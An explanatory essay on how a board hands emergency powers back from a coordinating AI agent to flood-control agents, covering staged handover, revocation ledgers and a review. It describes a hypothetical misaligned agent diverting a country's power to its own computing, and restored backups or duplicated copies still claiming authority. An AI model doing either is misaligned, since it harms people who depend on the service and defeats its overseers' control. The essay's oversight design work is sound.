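Information should go back first, and each installation's powers and controls should then follow together. A pumping station's agent that regains the controls before it knows that the storage basin is full can do harm within minutes. If it regains the duty to keep the water down before it has working credentials, it has no way to fulfil that duty, which Marino and colleagues call an ungrounded duty.

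### Stopping the agent and restoring the service

Perez describes a scenario in which abruptly stopping a misaligned agent does not prevent a disaster. The agent allocates a country's energy and diverts power to its own computing, which shuts down the desalination plants that supply most of the drinking water. Halting the agent ends the diversion, but the plants need days to recover, and the population has no other source of water until then. The scenario is hypothetical, but Perez notes that a bloom of cyanobacteria shut down most of Israel's desalination capacity in September 2026.

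To illustrate what a planned return could add, suppose the country uses 100 units of water a day and has 150 in storage, and the plants recover over five days.

| Day | Plants produce | Normal use of 100 | Use cut to 60 from the first day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50 left in storage | 90 left |
| 2 | 25 | Storage empty, 25 short | 55 left |
| 3 | 50 | 50 short | 45 left |
| 4 | 75 | 25 short | 60 left |
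| 5 | 100 | Supply meets demand | 100 left |

The plants recover equally fast in both cases. Rationing prevents the shortage only if it starts at once, before anyone is thirsty. Perez proposes something similar for hospitals, banks and utilities, which would have to maintain a defined minimum service during an AI-related interruption but would not have to restore full service immediately.

The energy agent caused the failure, so it should lose its authority at once, while the water supply returns in stages as the plants recover. A's position at the end of the flood is different. If A has done its job well, the water defences depend on its orders, and cutting it off before the other agents are ready could cause the flooding that the board appointed it to prevent. In that case, A should keep its authority over each installation until that installation's agent takes over, or until 18:00 at the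 latest. If the engineer believes that A is the danger, she should cut it off immediately and rely on safe settings that the board has prepared for every gate and pump.

### A handover in order

American emergency services organise their responses through the Incident Command System (ICS), which puts one commander, or a joint command, in charge of an incident. ICS has one procedure for transferring command and another, called demobilisation, for releasing people and equipment. The flood group can borrow from both procedures.

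Someone first has to judge that the handover can begin. In ICS, planning staff draft the demobilisation plan and the commander approves it. A could likewise draft the plan, since it knows the most about its own orders, but the engineer should approve the plan using gauges that A doesn't control. The board appointed A because the agents had no time to agree, so she has to decide whether they now have enough time. They may have it hours before the river returns to normal.

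Perez surveyed forty instruments of AI governance and found none that specifies who may authorise a return to service, or on what evidence. He contrasts this with the case of Anthropic's models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using them, and Anthropic, which couldn't sort its users by nationality, withdrew both models from everyone. It restored access in stages after training a classifier to block the safeguard bypass that had prompted the order. Each stage depended on evidence that the problem was under control, a principle that also applies to handing back emergency powers.

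The next step is the briefing, which should cover the current situation, objectives and priorities, organisation, resources and the communications plan, according to *Lesson 7* of a training course from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). FEMA's *Transfer of Command Procedures* recommends a face-to-face handover where possible, and says that everyone involved should be told the date and time it takes effect. Agents cannot meet in person, but they can still ask each other questions, which is the useful part of such a meeting. A's briefing should also list its unfinished orders and the forecasts it is least sure of. The gates and pumps should send their own logs alongside it, in case A's account is incomplete or wrong.

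In an example from Fire Engineering's *Transfer of Command*, the officer of the first fire engine to reach a burning house takes command. When a battalion chief arrives, he gets a quick but thorough briefing, then announces by radio that he has been briefed and is assuming command. He puts the engine officer in charge of operations. Command changes when the incoming officer accepts it, so someone is always in command, and the person who knows the most about the fire stays to help.

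The flood group should copy this, but with stricter confirmation. A language model can easily reply "briefing received" without having understood it. Each agent should therefore write a plan for the next two hours from its own readings and use its own credentials to make one small adjustment to its equipment. The group also needs a test that the fire service doesn't. A is handing over to eight agents, including itself, that must decide together, so they should reach at least one joint decision without A's direction before the engineer treats the handover as complete.

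Demobilisation adds a planned order of release, with a check on each crew before it leaves. A can give up its most dangerous powers first, as soon as the need for them passes, then the pumping stations one at a time. It should give up control of joint reservoir releases last, since they were the main reason for having a coordinator. The weakness of a staged return is that for an hour or two A controls only some of the installations. Two agents may both think they control a pump, or neither may. A single record of who controls each installation prevents this, as long as every change removes the old controller and names the new one in the same step.

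### What happens to the coordinator's decisions

If all of A's orders lapsed at 18:00, the gates would have no settings, but if they all stayed in force, A would keep governing the group through them.

If the European Parliament or the Council revokes the Commission's power to adopt delegated acts under Article 97 of the AI Act, the acts already in force remain valid. A company that has redesigned a product to comply with one of them can therefore continue to rely on it. Removing the act requires a separate step.

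This is a good rule for decisions that others have relied on, but A's orders deserve less protection. A delegated act enters into force only after the Parliament and the Council have had months to object, whereas most of A's orders took effect within seconds, without prior review. They should stand only provisionally, with a named reviewer and a deadline.

| A's decision | What happens at 18:00 | Who deals with it |
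|---|---|---|
| Open a gate at 18:30 | Lapses | The reservoir's agent decides afresh |
| Give A's reservoir first claim on electricity | Lapses | The power-supply agent returns to its usual rules |
| Release water at the current rate | Stands until 19:00 | The reservoir's agent keeps or changes the rate |
| Tell the lower town to stay indoors | Stands until someone replaces it | The engineer, through the warnings agent |
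| Hire four mobile pumps | Stands as a contract | The board keeps or returns the pumps |
| Send water down the spillway | Can't be undone | The board repairs damage and compensates farmers |

The board also has to decide what happens if a reviewer misses the deadline. An unreviewed release rate should probably stay in place, because the gate needs some setting, but the engineer should get an alert. A decision that benefits A should never be extended just because nobody reviewed it.

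The entries in the last row are the hardest to deal with afterwards, so the board should keep that row short from the start. Perez suggests that for certain actions the law could require an interval between the instruction and its irreversible effect, during which an authorised person can intervene. For example, a bank could hold a payment to a pump supplier for an hour before settling it, or a system could keep deleted files recoverable. He would make exceptions where delay is itself dangerous, as it often is with an order to open the spillway.

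### When a backup brings old authority back

After a flood, engineers may have to restore damaged software from a backup, which can undo a withdrawal of authority. If A crashes at 19:00 and someone restores the copy saved at 15:00, the restored A will have the coordinator's token and a record of being in charge, but no record of the handover. Someone might also start a second copy of A to share the work, and each copy could then claim A's whole budget.

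In Zhu and Wang's protocol for agents that rewrite themselves, authority belongs to a numbered generation of an agent, not to its files. A restored backup is therefore a new generation that needs a new authorisation, even if its files are identical to those of an earlier version. The central ledger also enforces these rules:

1. A new version can receive no more than its predecessor has left.
2. If one version splits into several, they divide what is left. No two of them can hold the same single-holder permission.
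3. Every generation carries the identifiers of all its ancestors. When someone revokes an ancestor, the ledger permanently refuses all generations descended from it, including copies that were offline at the time.
4. A restored backup can't reuse an old approval or recover a budget that earlier versions have spent.

For a budget, the rules guarantee that:

spent by all versions + still available to active versions ≤ original grant

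Suppose A may change a gate 30 times. It has made 5 changes by 15:00 and a total of 20 by 17:00, when it crashes while still coordinator. The 15:00 backup records 25 changes remaining, but the ledger allows it only 10. Once the board has revoked the grant, the backup can make no more changes. It could become coordinator again only if an independent source issued a new grant and no old version was still active. The protocol acts on revocations in the ledger, so the board should enter one at 18:00 even though the grant expires by itself.

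A also has an ordinary job at its own reservoir, which complicates revocation because, in Zhu and Wang's model, a population of versions has only one current source of authority. The board would have to register A's two roles separately so that it could revoke the coordinator's authority without also shutting A out of its own gate.

Zhu and Wang tested a prototype on 32 cases, 14 that it should allow and 18 that it should refuse. The cases to refuse included copies that duplicated a budget, backups that reused old authority and candidates that certified themselves. The prototype decided all 32 correctly with both methods of sending commands. Zhu and Wang also applied four simpler rules, which they wrote as stand-ins for existing approaches.

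| Rule | Correct decisions out of 32 |
|---|---|
| Authority lasts as long as the agent's session | 14 |
| Every changed version loses its authority | 18 |
| Revocation follows the links of delegation | 23 |
| Each new version must stay within its parent's limits | 29 |
| Full protocol | 32 |

The rule that scored 29 fails because two copies can each stay within their parent's limits and together exceed them. It is still the most tempting shortcut, since it checks every new version. The rule that refuses every change makes no unsafe decisions, but it blocks all 14 legitimate changes, so the flood group would have to issue a new grant after every software repair.

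A separately written checker accepted all 64 original records of these runs and rejected 28 that the researchers had altered. The researchers also applied the ledger to versions of two public systems, OurArk and the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose agents can modify themselves or produce descendants. In both, the new version could act and the system refused the old one. The Darwin Gödel Machine test used one scripted edit instead of the system's usual open-ended change.

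These results are good evidence that the rules are consistent with one another, but Zhu and Wang chose the cases and the correct answers. Their prototype also doesn't verify signatures or establish who is sending a command, and a real deployment would have to do both. The protection covers only equipment that checks the ledger, so a gate that skips the check would still carry out commands from the restored A.

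### The end of the flood, hour by hour

The river peaks at 15:00. The group still needs A, but the engineer asks it to start its briefing and keep the briefing up to date, because she may need it at short notice.

By 16:00, the readings on both independent gauges have been falling for most of an hour. The engineer asks the eight agents to agree on a trial release plan without A's direction, and they do so in four minutes. She decides they can negotiate fast enough again and starts the handover. A gives up its powers to order an evacuation and to open the spillway.

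At 16:30, A sends its briefing and the equipment sends its logs. Pumping stations 1 and 3 each produce a sensible two-hour plan, change a pump's speed with their own credentials and announce that they have resumed control. Station 2 also announces that it has resumed control, but its plan repeats the speeds that A ordered at 15:50, when the river was half a metre higher.

The station has lost its own schedule for which pumps run, when each one rests and how much power they draw. A's first order overwrote it at 12:20, and since then the station's agent has asked A what to do next. If the engineer had accepted the announcement, she would have learned this only after 18:00, when the instructions stopped.

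At 17:00 she looks for a backup of the station's agent. The 15:00 backup is no use because it lacks the schedule and still lists A as coordinator. The 11:00 backup contains the schedule, but that schedule was made for a low river and an empty storage basin. She restores only the schedule file, then gives the station's agent the latest readings and A's log so that it can revise the schedule itself.

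The vote on renewal opens at 17:15. A truthfully reports that station 2 can't yet manage without A, and asks for two more hours as coordinator. The request is reasonable, but granting such requests can make temporary authority permanent when a group has lost skills. The voters refuse because station 2 needs A's knowledge, which A can share without commanding anyone.

The grant ends at 18:00. The reservoir agents resume making their joint decisions, and the board tells the agents, its suppliers and the public that A is no longer in charge. Station 2 runs its pumps at a fixed speed that the engineer has approved. A may answer the station's questions but can no longer control the pumps. The fixed speed works because the river is falling. If the river were rising again, a fixed speed could be dangerous, and the board would do better to give A a new one-hour grant covering only station 2 than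 to renew its full authority.

By 19:00 the reservoir agents have reviewed the release rates and lowered one of them. Station 2 has finished revising its schedule and begins a one-hour trial with A's messages blocked. At 19:25 it starts two pumps at once and draws more power than the power-supply agent expected. The two agents agree to stagger the pumps, as they would have done before the flood. At 20:00 the engineer records that station 2 has resumed control, two hours after A lost its authority.

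### The review

The board should review the grant within a week or so, while the logs are complete and people still remember what happened. A can give evidence but shouldn't write the report. The record for this flood might look like this.

| Question | Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Did the group need the powers? | Gauge readings and the record of negotiations before noon | It needed joint control of releases. A never used its power to order an evacuation |
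| Did A stay within its scope? | Each controller's log, compared with the original grant | A made 71 of the 90 permitted gate changes. It also replaced station 2's schedule, which the grant didn't allow |
| Did the powers return? | Confirmations, and tests several days later | Seven installations had resumed control by 18:00, and station 2 had by 20:00 |

The board can test whether the group needed a coordinator by giving the noon readings to copies of the agents that don't know what happened next and timing how long they take to agree. If they usually agree within five minutes, the board may have appointed A too readily. A didn't use its power to order an evacuation, but might have needed it if the river had risen further. The board should keep that power in the next grant only if it can describe a realistic flood that would require it.

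To check that the powers have returned, the board can send a harmless order under A's old grant and confirm that the gates reject it. It can also start the 15:00 backup on an isolated copy of the system and see whether the simulated gates accept its orders. The board should also count how often the other agents still ask A what to do.

The fault at station 2 began when A gave an ordinary order setting pump speeds, which its grant allowed. The station's controller stored any lasting speed order as a new schedule, so A exceeded its scope without trying to. A stricter limit on pump speeds wouldn't have helped. The board needs to change the controller so that a coordinator's order temporarily overrides the schedule without replacing it. Perez also recommends that institutions keep offline copies of essential records and test whether they can restore them. Each station should therefore keep a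 copy of its schedule where no coordinator can change it, and the next rehearsal should end with station 2 running from that copy without help from A.
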